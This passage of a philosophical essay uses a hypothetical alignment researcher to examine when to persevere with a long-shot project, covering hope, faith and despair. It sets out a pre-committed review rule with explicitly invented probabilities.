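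Gabriel's attitude to risk doesn't justify carrying on for ever. At a 4% chance, carrying on and giving up are worth the same to him, and at 1% he too should give up. Rioux says that when the odds are very low, giving up will often be the better choice even for a hopeful person. She agrees with Martin that practical norms apply here, and thinks persevering is unreasonable when it undermines a person's other projects. Ruth might weigh ten years of her own life as Gabriel would, but it is much less clear that she may weigh her children's security that way, since they can't agree to the risk.

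Cheshire Calhoun worries that someone who keeps her "eyes on the prize" will ignore discouraging news. Rioux replies that a person can think less about the odds and still respond to new evidence, though she admits the balance is hard to keep. Fixed review dates would make it easier. Ruth could forget about the 2% on most working days because she knew when she would have to consider it again.

In *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, Jackson (2020) defends long-term commitments in another way. A person may start out believing the claim on which her commitment depends. If evidence against it builds up, she may have to give up the belief, but she can still have faith, which on Jackson's account needs less evidence. If she loses faith too, she may still hope. For example, a religious person whose credence in God has fallen to 0.2 might keep praying and attending church because she thinks knowing God would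 be so valuable if God exists.

Jackson grants that hope doesn't always justify acting as if the hoped-for thing were true. Suppose the ice on a lake is probably too thin to bear a person's weight. It would be foolish to cross it just to shorten a walk, however much one hoped it would hold. But if a child were trapped and there were no other way to reach her, crossing might be rational. In general, hope justifies more when success would bring a large gain, failure would do little harm, and success is more likely.

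These conditions are sensible, but "acting as if" doesn't distinguish planning for success from relying on it, and Ruth needs that distinction. A rescuer who crosses the ice isn't acting as if it will hold if she lies flat, ties a rope round her waist and leaves the other end with a friend. She is planning for the ice to hold without relying on it. Someone who believes the ice is solid might reasonably leave the rope at home. So as Ruth's commitment comes to depend on hope alone, she may be able to keep her plans, but she should stop relying on their success.

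### A review rule fixed in advance

Before she joins, Ruth agrees on a rule with her old colleague from the bank. They choose a test for each of the two chances that make up her 2%: the 20% chance that the method works and the 10% chance that companies then use it in time. They set the review for the last Friday of her third year. The method passes if an outside team gets it to work on a newer AI system than those the programme used. The companies pass if at least one of them has assigned its own engineers to try the method.

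Ruth gives each test a 25% chance of a pass and assumes the results are independent. A pass would raise her estimate of the chance that the method works to 50%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. The corresponding figures for the chance that companies will use it are 25% and 5%. All these numbers are invented.

| Result after three years | Chance of this result | Chance that the programme helps humanity survive |
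|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Only the method passes | 18.75% | 2.5% |
| Only the companies pass | 18.75% | 2.5% |
| Neither passes | 56.25% | 0.5% |

The last column averages 2% when weighted by how likely each result is. It has to, because Ruth can't expect a test to raise her credence on average. If every result she could imagine would make her more hopeful, she wouldn't really be testing anything.

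She also decides that she would not have left the bank for a chance below 1%. Under the rule, she therefore leaves if neither test is passed, which is the most likely result. Otherwise she may stay until a second review at the end of year six, the longest her savings allow.

If neither test is passed, Ruth first stops relying on the programme. She should never have counted on success at 2%, but after three years she has probably begun to assume smaller things, such as that the programme will keep paying her. From that Friday, she makes no promises that depend on the programme, tells her partner and the director, and starts applying for jobs. She then winds down her plans over the roughly six months she expects to need to find work, finishing the experiments that other people are waiting for and writing up what didn't work.

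She gives up imagining success last, if at all. Picturing the method working while on the train to her new job may do no harm, unless it stops her from settling in or makes a 0.5% chance feel larger. The order follows from how much harm being wrong would do, which is greatest for reliance and least for imagining. Someone who loses heart could easily do the reverse. She might stop picturing success in the third year, keep turning up until the seventh, and learn only when the programme closes that her savings won't last.

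At the review, Ruth should also ask whether the chance is still enough for her to stay, even if it hasn't changed. If one of her children has become seriously ill, she might reasonably leave with the chance at 2.5%, just as the older activist turned to smaller aims.

She should hold the review before the planned date if someone shows that the method can't work or could make catastrophe more likely, or if her savings no longer cover the time she would need to find a job. If she gets an ordinary rejection, she should add it to the list and keep to the planned date.

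The rule will be hardest for Ruth to follow when it requires her to leave. She will probably be able to argue that the outside team was careless or that the companies were about to say yes. Some of these arguments may be right, and she would be foolish to obey the rule if something important had happened that neither test could detect. So she lets her colleague grant one six-month extension, for a reason they both think she would have accepted before she joined.

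### Stopping a plan without despairing

Ruth can give up the programme without giving up hope for humanity. Only two percentage points of her 10% credence in survival came from scenarios involving the programme. If those two points fall to half a point and nothing else changes, her credence in survival is still at least 8.5%. MIRI likewise moved its main effort from alignment research to policy in 2024 while still hoping that humanity would survive.

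Milona and Stockdale, in *Despair*, analyse despair as a form of sadness. The despairing person still wants the outcome, but she believes or feels that it won't happen, and she experiences her reasons for taking it seriously as decisively defeated. Pursuing it or preparing for it seems pointless to her. She needn't think it impossible. Someone can despair of finding a partner while admitting that she might meet one.

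They give the example of an athlete whose injury keeps her out of a championship. She can no longer help her team win, so she has lost her reasons to try, but she may still watch the match on television and cheer. She would be closer to despair if she thought the team had no hope without her. After leaving the programme, Ruth can be like the athlete who cheers. She no longer has a reason to run its experiments, but she can read other groups' papers, donate to those groups and be delighted if one succeeds.

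Like hope, despair can persist against a person's judgement. Milona and Stockdale describe a medical student at the top of her class who believes she will get through, yet slips into despair when she thinks of the years ahead. So Ruth's despair on the night of a failed experiment wouldn't show that the chance of success was too small, just as her excitement after a good seminar didn't show that it was large enough. She shouldn't resign that night. She may also hope for success and despair of it at the same time. Milona and Stockdale now think this is possible, though many philosophers have thought it isn't. They suggest that people often mean this when they say they despair of something but part of them can't help hoping.

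Despair about one thing can also spread to others. Milona and Stockdale imagine a climate scientist who loses custody of her children. If being a mother was her only source of meaning, she may start to wonder what the point of her research is without them. People with several sources of meaning are better protected, and they can sometimes redirect a hope by asking what drew them to it. A philosopher who can't find an academic post may realise that she wanted to contribute to public debate, which she can do in other careers. Ruth may have joined to protect people from danger, to work on a hard problem or to be among people she admired, and she can look for each of these elsewhere.

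She may not manage this alone. Milona and Stockdale stress that it is often other people who remind someone in despair that her life still has meaning, and that not everyone has such people. Besides paying his staff until they find work, a director closing a programme could help them stay in touch. He could also make sure that anyone who has begun to doubt whether life is worth living sees a doctor before she has to think about her next job.
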